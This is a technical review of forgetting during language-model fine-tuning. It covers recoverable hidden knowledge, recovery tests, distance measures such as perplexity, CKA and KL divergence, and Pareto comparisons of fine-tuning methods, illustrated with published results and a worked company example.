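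To find out whether the model still held the old facts, the researchers took copies of it at different points in training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored near zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. Copies from the end of training scored 96%, although without retraining the model answered only about 20% of the old questions at that point. If anything, the comparison was biased against finding recovery, because the scores after retraining required the whole answer to match, while the scores without retraining required only the first token to be right.

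The facts had clearly survived. The skill of answering questions about them may have been lost and then relearned during the retraining, just as a model that already knew the facts had learned it in the first round of question training. This fits Zheng and colleagues' view that the model lost the alignment.

It also led them to a partial remedy, freezing the model's bottom layers, which process the input first. This raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

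### How long hidden knowledge lasts

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly fine-tuning hides an ability and how long the ability then survives. The researchers used an artificial language so that they would know every rule the model could forget. Each sequence begins as a single symbol, which a rule expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and four rounds of expansion produce 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work like synonyms.

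Luo and colleagues pretrained a small model (12.6 million parameters) on the full language. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The deleted expansions never appeared in the new data, but nothing in it contradicted them or penalized their use.

The generation probe measures whether the model still uses the deleted rules. At each checkpoint the model writes 8,192 sequences, and a parser counts how often they use a deleted rule. The representation probe measures whether the model still recognizes them. It takes a sequence $x$, replaces one expansion with a deleted synonym to get $Rx$, and compares the model's activations on the two:

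$$q^R=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\right]$$

Here $\hat h$ is the list of $d$ activations, put on a common scale, at the position where the model predicts the last token. A $q^R$ near 1 means the model treats the synonyms as equivalent. When the model stops recognizing the deleted rule, $q^R$ falls towards the value for two symbols with different meanings.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. The representation probe's score stayed close to 1 and started to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. In between, the model rarely produced the deleted rules but could still use them when reading. If the earlier part of a sequence contained them, it predicted the last token almost as well as possible.

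Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. Their optimizer, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps keep going in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions vary at random, they mostly cancel and the weight moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $D$ is therefore

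$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta}\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Across three learning rates, the time to suppress the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose their representations was inversely proportional to its square. Dividing the learning rate by 10 therefore makes suppression take 10 times as long and the loss of representations 100 times as long. This suggests that suppression comes from a consistent push by the new data, and the later loss from accumulated noise. If larger models behave the same way, a slow training run that stops once the behaviour has changed should do less lasting damage than a fast one.

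Two further experiments by Luo and colleagues support the role of noise. In one, they changed the loss so that training stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. In the other, they pulled the weights gently back towards their pretrained values, which delayed or prevented the decay without slowing the suppression.

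They then tried something closer to ordinary language, pretraining a model with about 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, French disappeared from its output well before step 100. To check whether the model could still process French, they compared its activations on real sentences with those on the same sentences with most of the words shuffled. The two should differ if the ability remains, and the difference began to fade only after about 100 steps. When retrained on both languages, a copy from step 100 recovered its French almost at once, while copies from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much retraining as a model never trained on French. An English–Turkish pair gave similar results.

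In this model the ability was easy to recover for only a short time, since 100 steps is about 3.3 million tokens of training. A drop after brief fine-tuning may therefore be a real loss. The model was also tiny by current standards. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation only in limited cases when they trained two coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use only certain formatting styles. How long a hidden ability stays recoverable in a large model is still unknown.

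### Facts that return during fine-tuning

Palit and colleagues found that a model can stop recalling old facts and then recall them again during the same training run. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and tested it on 422 old facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. It recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. The new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages in some runs, and about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know in others. None of the old facts appeared in the fine-tuning data.

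The table also shows the effect of removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
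| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

In an experiment using facts about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later began to decline slowly. Training never repeated the old facts, so the model must have still stored the ones it later recovered, even when it couldn't recall them.

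The explanation separates two changes in the model's activations. For an old fact $a$, the change since the start of fine-tuning is

$$h_a(t)-h_a(0)=\Delta\bar h(t)+\varepsilon_a(t)$$

where $\Delta\bar h$ is a shift that all the old facts share and $\varepsilon_a$ is specific to one fact. The shared shift favours the new answers over the old ones, but it leaves the differences between the old facts intact. The specific changes slowly damage those differences.

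Palit and colleagues saw both effects in a small model trained on invented biographies. At its worst, the model recalled only 12% of the affected facts, but for 86% of them it still ranked the right answer first among the answers used in the old set. When they subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The shared shift helps at first because it makes all the new answers more likely. Later it makes the new facts harder to tell apart, so training reverses it. With real products, the reversal never happened and the old facts stayed hidden. Palit and colleagues think the shift stays useful there because a product is a clue to its maker, as a car model is to its carmaker. But the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the only pretrained model tested was OLMo.

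The edit restored many old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. But the edited model also lost some of the new facts, so part of the recovery could come from undoing the training. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared it with the unedited model at an earlier training step, when that model knew as many new facts as the edited one. For real products, the edited model recalled 7 to 15 points more of the old facts. The edit therefore does more than undo the training, but the 24-point improvement at step 400 overstates its benefit, since it shrinks to 7 points when the two models know equally many new facts.

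Failed elicitation can also affect the starting model. In the first 30 steps of fine-tuning, OLMo's recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 54 of them wrongly, but for 47 of these it ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, and only a word that wasn't an answer ranked higher. All the facts it gained were among those 47. Fine-tuning had made the model more inclined to answer, without teaching it any of these facts.

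### Does the cause matter to the user?

A user who gets a worse answer has lost something in practice, even if the weights still hold the better one and a different prompt would bring it back. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, whether or not the underlying knowledge remains. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a nutrition model whose rate of acknowledging that a query was not about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. Developers also can't assume that a change of style is harmless. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified classifier that imitating a teacher's preferred wording can itself cause wrong answers, even when every training example is correct.

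The objection is a good reason to report the score under the prompt that users will actually use. But the cause still matters because it decides the remedy:

| Cause | What is likely to help |
|---|---|
| The marking program misses the answer | A better program, or a stricter request for the format |
| The model infers the wrong task | A clearer prompt, worked examples or a little retraining |
| The weights no longer hold the ability | Retraining with old data mixed in, or going back to the starting model |
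| The model has no spare capacity | A larger model, or less new material |

The last row reflects Marek and colleagues' finding that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, even when training includes old data. Thede and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it does by default, which helps with the same diagnosis.

By contrast, a developer who trains a model to stop giving harmful instructions wants the ability to be gone. Luo and colleagues point out that suppressing a behaviour does not ensure that the model has lost the ability behind it. If a new prompt or brief retraining brings the behaviour back, the safety training has only hidden the ability.

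### What a recovery test can prove

If a new prompt restores the score without giving away the answers, the ability was in the weights. The ability may still be there even if the prompt fails. Luo and colleagues gave their model the first halves of sequences, written partly with deleted rules, and had it complete them. It used almost only the rules it had kept, although other tests showed that it still recognized the deleted ones.

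The starting model needs the same prompt for a fair comparison. Suppose worked examples raise the contract model's code score from 36% to 41%, above the starting model's original 40%. If the same examples raise the starting model's score to 45%, the gap is still 4 points, and the examples have recovered none of the loss.

Probing has a different weakness, because the probe is often a small classifier trained to read information from the model's activations, and it may learn the task on its own. To guard against this, Luo and colleagues trained their classifier only on sequences with kept rules and tested it on sequences with deleted rules. Even a careful probe shows only that the information is present. The model's predictions on sequences with deleted rules provided evidence that it could still use that information.

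If an ability returns after retraining, the model may have learned it again rather than kept it. For facts, Zheng and colleagues' solution of retraining on some and testing on others works well, because learning one invented person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. It doesn't work for skills, since practice on some arithmetic problems makes a model better at others. Testing a skill requires a comparison with a model that never had it and gets the same retraining.

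In the bilingual experiment, a model trained only on English learned French faster than one starting from random weights, because the languages share structure. If a fine-tuned model were compared only with the one starting from random weights, its faster learning could be mistaken for retained French when it came only from its English training.

Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of what survived, because an ability can be slow to relearn without being gone. In the artificial language, longer training suppressed the deleted rules more strongly, so relearning became slower even though the probe could still decode them almost perfectly.

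No one has a copy of a commercial chat model that lacks only the ability in question, so the contract company would do best to test facts. It could collect facts that the starting model knew and the contract model now gets wrong, retrain the contract model on half of them, and test it on the other half. As controls, it could retest the contract model without retraining to see how many answers return by chance, and include questions that the starting model also got wrong to see how much of the improvement comes from better formatting or guessing.

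Recovering an ability by editing the weights is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model kept it, because the edit also uses the starting model's weights. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) split each weight matrix's change into directions and remove the weak ones, which they regard as noise. They tested this on two models, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks. On benchmarks where scores had fallen by at least 3 points, the edit recovered 81% of the loss on average, and the models kept 97% of their target-task scores. But removing the whole change would recover 100% of the loss by restoring the starting model.

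Palit and colleagues recovered lost abilities by removing the strongest direction in the weight change, while Abro and Tahir did so by removing the weak ones, so the damage doesn't always lie in the same part of the change. Either edit could be useful to a developer who has both the original and fine-tuned weights, but a customer who has only the fine-tuned model has to rely on prompts, probes or retraining.

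## Can forgetting be measured without benchmarks?

Benchmarks cover only some of what a model could lose, so researchers also compare the starting model with the fine-tuned one directly, without scoring any answers. They mainly use four measures.

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or perplexity | How well each model predicts general text | A sample of text |
| Weight distance | The weights before and after | Both sets of weights |
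| Representation similarity | The models' activations on the same text | Access to the activations and a sample of text |
| KL divergence | The probabilities the models give to possible answers | Both models' token probabilities and a set of prompts |

All four measure how much the model has changed, and a model can change a great deal without forgetting anything.

### Loss and perplexity on general text

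Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so an obvious check is whether it still predicts ordinary text as well as before. On a text of $N$ tokens, the average loss and the perplexity are

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\qquad \mathrm{PPL}(\theta)=e^{L(\theta)}$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. The measure of forgetting is the rise in loss, $L(\theta)-L(\theta_0)$. If the loss goes from 2.00 to 2.10, perplexity goes from 7.4 to 8.2.

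A small collection of documents contains millions of tokens, so the loss estimate has little noise. Loss also changes smoothly during training, which is why researchers fit scaling laws to it.

However, the average loss gives every token the same weight, whether or not it matters to a user. Suppose one token in a thousand is a name that the model has forgotten, and its probability falls from 90% to 1%. The average loss rises by only 0.0045. If instead every token becomes 5% less probable because the model has shifted slightly toward legal wording, the average loss rises by 0.051. The second increase is 11 times as large, although the shift may not change any of the model's answers.

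The choice of text for measuring perplexity matters too. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on news-style or biomedical documents and concluded that ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its raw pretrained version. For example, after training on the news documents, Qwen3-8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 47.4% to 53.9%, closer to the raw model's 56.5%, while its instruction following fell by 10 points. A model moving in this direction might predict web pages better but follow instructions worse, so perplexity on web pages would show an improvement. Conversations would be a better sample for a chat model.

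Developers often track loss on held-out examples of the target task, but that loss is a poor warning sign of forgetting. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH benchmark and tested it on ARC-Challenge during training.

| Training step | Held-out loss on MATH | MATH accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 48.1% | 66.9% |
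| 500 | 0.92 | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 61.2% | 49.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 62.4% | 45.2% |

Khan and colleagues link forgetting to the rise in held-out loss after step 1,000. But by then the model had lost 14.6 of the 21.7 points it would eventually lose on ARC-Challenge, while the held-out loss was still falling. A developer who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss, which is common practice, would have kept a model with two thirds of the eventual drop in ARC-Challenge score.

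### Why weight distance misleads

The simplest weight measure is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights:

$$D=\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

It requires no text at all, and many methods for preventing forgetting work by keeping it small. But the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its length. The two-weight network that forgot its old item shows why. Its output is $w_1+w_2$ on the old item and $w_1$ on the new one, both outputs should be 1, and training starts from $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$. Three possible end points all get the new item right:

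| New weights | Distance moved | Output on the new item | Output on the old item |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1=1$, $w_2=1$ | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |
| $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$ | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1=1$, $w_2=2$ | 1.41 | 1 | 3 |

The network that ends at (1, 0) moves further than the one that ends at (1, 1), yet it forgets nothing. It moves the same distance as the one that ends at (1, 2), which has the largest error on the old item. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the old output unchanged, while raising both changes it quickly.

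*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (ICML 2026) describes the same problem in full-sized models and calls it the drift paradox. Two models can move about equally far from their starting weights but differ widely in how well they keep their broad abilities. The paper attributes the damage to updates concentrated in directions of high curvature, where the loss rises steeply as the weights move. Models kept more of their abilities, at the same training performance, when the updates turned towards flatter directions.

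A small distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning doesn't rule out forgetting either. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study cases where fine-tuning on a few examples changes unrelated behaviour, even though the weights barely move. For training with squared error, they prove a minimum size for this side effect. The minimum depends on how much the weight directions used in fine-tuning overlap with those that affect the model's other behaviour.

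An obvious repair is to count a change more heavily when it affects an important weight:

$$D_F=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $F_i$, taken from the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to weight $i$. Calculating it for old abilities requires prompts from the old tasks, so the measure loses much of the advantage of needing only weights. Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move, so a direction that was harmless at the start can become harmful later. If so, importance values calculated on the starting model are reliable only very close to it.

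Counting how many weights changed is no better, because the count depends on how the computer stores numbers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested the idea that RL forgets little because it changes few weights. It found that most weights stayed the same only because training used bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant digits. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding erases a change of 0.00001. When the training was repeated in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

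### Trajectory lock-in

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports a pattern it calls trajectory lock-in. Under fixed training conditions, runs tend to follow the same curve relating broad ability to loss on the target task. Many methods meant to prevent forgetting change how fast a model moves along this curve but do not shift the curve.

A penalty on weight distance can seem to reduce forgetting when it only slows training. Suppose the contract company's ordinary run gains 25 points on contracts after 1,000 steps and loses 4.5 elsewhere, while a run with the penalty gains 15 points and loses 2 in the same number of steps. If the ordinary run had also lost 2 points when its gain reached 15, the company could have got the same result without the penalty by stopping early.

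Padmanabhan and colleagues' results contain a possible example. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the news documents, a penalty on KL divergence reduced the drop in its MATH score from 13.4 points to 1.1, but also reduced its gain on the news questions from 18.2 points to 10.9. With LoRA, however, the same model gained 18.6 points on the news questions and lost 0.9 on MATH, so the trade-off was not fixed. According to the lock-in paper, escaping the trade-off is possible but requires changing the directions of the updates.

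### Similarity of internal representations

Activations are closer to behaviour than weights are, because they reflect the combined effect of the weights on a given text. But comparing activations neuron by neuron can mislead. If two neurons swapped roles and their outgoing weights were swapped to match, every output would stay the same even though the activations had changed. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by measuring how similar the texts' activations are to one another within each model, then comparing those patterns of similarity between models.

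Both models read the same $n$ texts. The matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold their activations, with one row per text. The table $K=XX^\top$ then records how similar the starting model's activations are for each pair of texts, and $L=YY^\top$ does the same for the fine-tuned model. After subtracting row and column averages from both tables, to give $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

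A value of 1 means that the two tables match, apart from their scale.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a variant of CKA based only on each text's nearest neighbours. They ran it on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the target task, and compared models that had reached similar accuracy on that task. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. The SFT models had also lost more on benchmarks, and their low similarity suggests that this loss was not only due to answer format. However, the similarity score does not show which abilities the change affected, or whether it harmed any.

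A model can also stop showing an ability in its output while its representations stay intact, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language. A measure of representations would have shown almost no forgetting well after their model had stopped using the deleted rules.

Some researchers study circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a particular task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified 297 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that Qwen2.5-3B uses to answer chemistry questions. After fine-tuning on science questions, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model still used about 52% of these heads and the reinforcement learning (RL) model about 68%. The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities. But chemistry was part of the target task, so the overlap measures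 how much the model changed the way it answers the new questions and doesn't directly test the circuits behind its old abilities.

### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible answers, KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping them changes the result. Suppose the starting model gives a short reply to a question half the time and a long one half the time. After fine-tuning, it gives the short reply 99% of the time. With $P$ as the starting model and $Q$ as the fine-tuned one,

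$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}=1.61$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}=0.64$$

Shenfeld and colleagues call the first direction forward KL and the second reverse KL. If the long reply disappears, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL levels off at 0.69. Forward KL is therefore very sensitive to a model dropping something it used to do. If the model had instead gone from 99% short replies to an even mix, the two values would have swapped, with forward KL at 0.64. The usual RL objective penalizes drift using reverse KL.

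A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate forward KL by sampling answers from the starting model and averaging $\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This average is the rise in loss on those answers. Forward KL therefore resembles the perplexity test, except that the starting model generates the text from the prompts, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

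### The KL forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that a single number predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts from the new task only. If the claim holds, a developer can use prompts they already have to estimate damage to old abilities, without knowing what those abilities are.

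They tested it most thoroughly on a small image network, using a task called ParityMNIST. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on both this task and FashionMNIST, which involves classifying pictures of clothing by type. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much of FashionMNIST it forgot.

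Because many answers are correct, training can reach full accuracy in different ways. RL rewarded any correct digit. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for each parity. With 15 learning rates and checkpoints saved during training, each method produced about 500 results. Forgetting followed one curve when plotted against forward KL, for RL and both kinds of SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to each candidate measure and report $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

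| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance | 0.58 |
| Activation change, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

A correlation this strong could still have a common cause, such as a high learning rate that raises both KL and forgetting. The oracle-label experiment addresses this by choosing labels that keep KL low. For each image, the oracle takes the starting network's probabilities, removes the wrong digits and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the starting network gave each of the five even digits 16%, the oracle gives each 20%. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.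 Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm.

The relationship may be tighter in the toy network than elsewhere. The network's two tasks share the same ten outputs, so the output for the digit 7 also stands for a type of clothing. Training the network to label every digit 0 or 1 suppresses the other eight outputs, which it needs to classify FashionMNIST images. A language model's tasks also share tokens, but their answers are long sequences, and learning to avoid some sequences on one task need not suppress the answers to another.

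The fit was weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, measured forgetting on six benchmarks, and got an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates and point out that the errors average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero, so this isn't evidence of noise. They also acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger KL on the new task should disrupt old abilities.

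### Later tests of the law

| Test | Runs | Prompts or text for KL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, toy network | About 500 per method | New task | $R^2=0.96$ |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | Dozens | New task | $R^2=0.71$ |
| Chen and colleagues | 18 | New task | Correlation 0.52 |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues, news | 6 per correlation | Training documents | Correlations from 0.22 to 0.54 |
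| Padmanabhan and colleagues, biomedicine | 6 per correlation | Training documents | Correlations from −0.55 to 0.39 |
| Khan and colleagues | Several methods, including RL | New task | Forgetting rises steadily with KL |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | One SFT model and one RL model | Old tasks | The model with the higher KL forgot less |

A correlation of 0.52 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.27, far below the original 0.71. But Chen and colleagues combined three target tasks on which KL has very different scales. Their SFT runs have KL values between 3 and 61 on IFEval and MMLU, and between 797 and 1,255 on the Countdown puzzles. The larger values are probably totals over whole answers, which grow with answer length. When calculated separately for each task from the six runs they list, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

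These higher figures come largely from the contrast between RL and SFT. On every task and for both models, the RL run had a lower KL and a smaller general drop than either SFT run. Among the SFT runs alone, the relationship nearly disappears. Chen and colleagues trained each model once on its own correct answers and once on answers from a larger model. The run with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six resulting pairs. On MMLU, for instance, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points with a KL of 39 but 28.9 with a KL of 48.

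The same explanation fits the other studies. Khan and colleagues find a strong relationship between KL and forgetting, but their plot has SFT methods at one end, with high KL and heavy forgetting, and RL at the other. Their own method, which trains on answers from the model's earlier checkpoints, falls near RL. Two groups this far apart will produce a clear upward trend even if KL and forgetting are unrelated within each group. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared no RL runs, so their data didn't include this contrast.

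Runs that differ mainly in the strength of fine-tuning produce a clearer trend than runs that differ mainly in method, as with the correlations between benchmarks. The toy experiment varied the learning rate by a factor of more than 300, which took the network from almost no change to heavy damage, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues' main comparison of fine-tuning methods used one learning rate for each model and dataset.

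There were also only six runs. A correlation based on six points has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of Padmanabhan and colleagues' eight correlations is. A measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.5 to 0.9. The evidence against the law from the negative biomedicine results is therefore weak, as is the evidence for it from the positive news results.

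Rojas Nunez and colleagues' counterexample is harder to weigh. Their RL model had a larger KL than their SFT model but kept more of its earlier abilities. They used one base model, and the RL run continued from the SFT model, so they didn't compare the two methods from the same starting point. They also defined KL on prompts from the old tasks, so the result doesn't test the law as Shenfeld and colleagues state it. It does show that even on old tasks, a larger change in output can go with less forgetting.

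Khan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a link. If each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, they prove that the change in a model's average score can't exceed

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\right]$$

This is a guarantee about prompts from the old task, so it can't explain why KL on the new task would predict forgetting. It is also loose. A KL of 0.02 allows a change of 20 points, and a KL of 0.5 allows 100 points, which is no limit at all. A 200-token answer reaches a total of 0.5 with an average of only 0.0025 per token. (A tighter version of the proof halves the limit, but long answers exceed that almost as easily.)

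These tests support a narrower claim than the original. KL on the new task is a good sign of how much a given recipe has changed a model, and it distinguishes methods that cause little forgetting from those that cause a lot. It has not reliably ranked similar methods, and no single KL value marks harmful forgetting in every case. In Chen and colleagues' runs, one model lost 14 points with a KL of 3, while another lost nothing with a KL of 71.

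### Using a substitute in practice

These measures are most useful as an early warning. The contract company could run three versions of its training, from gentle to aggressive, and test each one on its full benchmark suite. If the drop in general benchmark scores passes 3 points when KL reaches a certain value, the company can monitor KL in later runs of the same recipe and stop for a full test when it reaches that value. It would have to repeat the calibration for a different model, task or training method.

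Substitutes also help when the old tasks are unknown. The company could take a few thousand prompts customers sent to the original chat model, calculate KL on each, and have someone read the answers that changed most. This requires no reference answers and might reveal a problem that no benchmark covers, such as worse answers to customers who write in Portuguese. Grouping the prompts by language or subject would show where the model has changed, though only reading or marking the answers can show whether they got worse.

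A single average over new-task prompts can't identify which ability was lost. The starting model's training history is a better guide. For each of seven benchmarks, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared how much post-training had raised the score with how much fine-tuning on documents then lowered it. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Instruction following, mathematics and code had gained most and were usually the first to decline. A developer who has scores for both the raw and instruction-tuned versions of a model can use them to decide what to test first.

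A short probe run can also give a warning before the full training run. The developer fine-tunes briefly, measures the change and extrapolates. In Khan and colleagues' run on MATH, a probe covering the first tenth of training would have found a loss of 7.8 points on ARC-Challenge. That is a clear warning, but extrapolating in a straight line would have given a loss of 78 points, and the actual loss was 21.7. A probe that finds no damage is less informative, because safety damage may start slowly and then accelerate, as Springer and colleagues predict.

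## How should gain and loss be combined to compare fine-tuning methods?

Every fine-tuning method has settings that trade gain against loss, so no method has a single value for either. The learning rate, the length of training, the LoRA rank and the strength of a penalty on drift all affect how far a model moves from its starting point. For example, when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with SFT to call software tools, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the target task than a more aggressive run, but 9.27 points higher on general abilities. A researcher who ran only the aggressive configuration would blame SFT for a loss that came mostly from the settings.

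A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately, because a learning rate that suits one method can be far too high for another. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this for LoRA and nine of its variants. PiSSA, a variant that starts training from the strongest directions in the original weights, needed a learning rate about a tenth of LoRA's. After tuning, all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other in mathematics accuracy on a small Qwen3 model. Of the 64 papers on LoRA methods that they checked, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They compared only target performance, so the tuned methods could still differ in how much they forget.

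### The Pareto frontier

A better way to compare methods is to run each one at several settings and plot every run's target gain against its general drop. One run dominates another if it gains more and loses less, so anyone who cares only about these two numbers would prefer it. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto frontier.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) draws this kind of plot by varying the settings that matter most for each method. It varies the learning rate for full fine-tuning, and the rank, scaling and placement of the added weights for LoRA. For its own method, which trains a small part of a model's memory layers, it varies the learning rate and the number of memory entries updated.

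A Pareto frontier of gain and loss doesn't require anyone to decide how much gain makes up for a lost point, but it usually leaves several runs to choose from.

### PEFT-Arena

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with ten methods that train only a small number of parameters. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a raw pretrained model, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. They trained each model on either 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical ones. The mathematics score averages MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, and the medical score averages eleven benchmarks. They measured general ability with IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers.

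One of the methods, orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), multiplies each weight matrix by a rotation instead of adding something to it:

$$W^*=W_0R,\qquad R^\top R=I$$

A rotation preserves the length of every vector and the angle between any two, so the new matrix stretches its inputs by the same amounts as the old one, but in different directions. To save parameters, OFT divides the inputs into blocks and rotates each block separately. With a block size of 32, it trains 17.6 million parameters in the Qwen model.

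VeRA resembles LoRA, but it fixes the two thin tables at random values, shares them between layers, and trains only short lists of numbers that scale the tables' entries. It trains 1.4 million parameters in the same model.

Huang and colleagues made 18 SFT runs for each combination of model and target, since some methods appear in several sizes. These are some of the results for Qwen after mathematics training:

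| Method | Target gain | General drop | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 15.33 | 12.74 | Yes |
| OFT, block 128 | 12.47 | 9.99 | Yes |
| OFT, block 32 | 11.63 | 2.60 | Yes |
| VeRA | 4.13 | −0.38 | Yes |
| OFT, block 64 | 10.93 | 11.00 | No |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 10.07 | 8.76 | No |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 9.23 | 22.19 | No |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.17 | 7.75 | No |

(VeRA's general score rose from 46.97 to 47.25, which is 0.28 points, although the paper gives the rise as 0.38.)

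Four of the 18 runs are on the frontier. OFT with block 32 is at least as good on both measures as 13 of the 14 runs off the frontier, including every LoRA run.

### Choosing a run with a weighted score

To choose among the four, a user has to say how much a lost point matters. The simplest way is to subtract a multiple of the drop from the gain:

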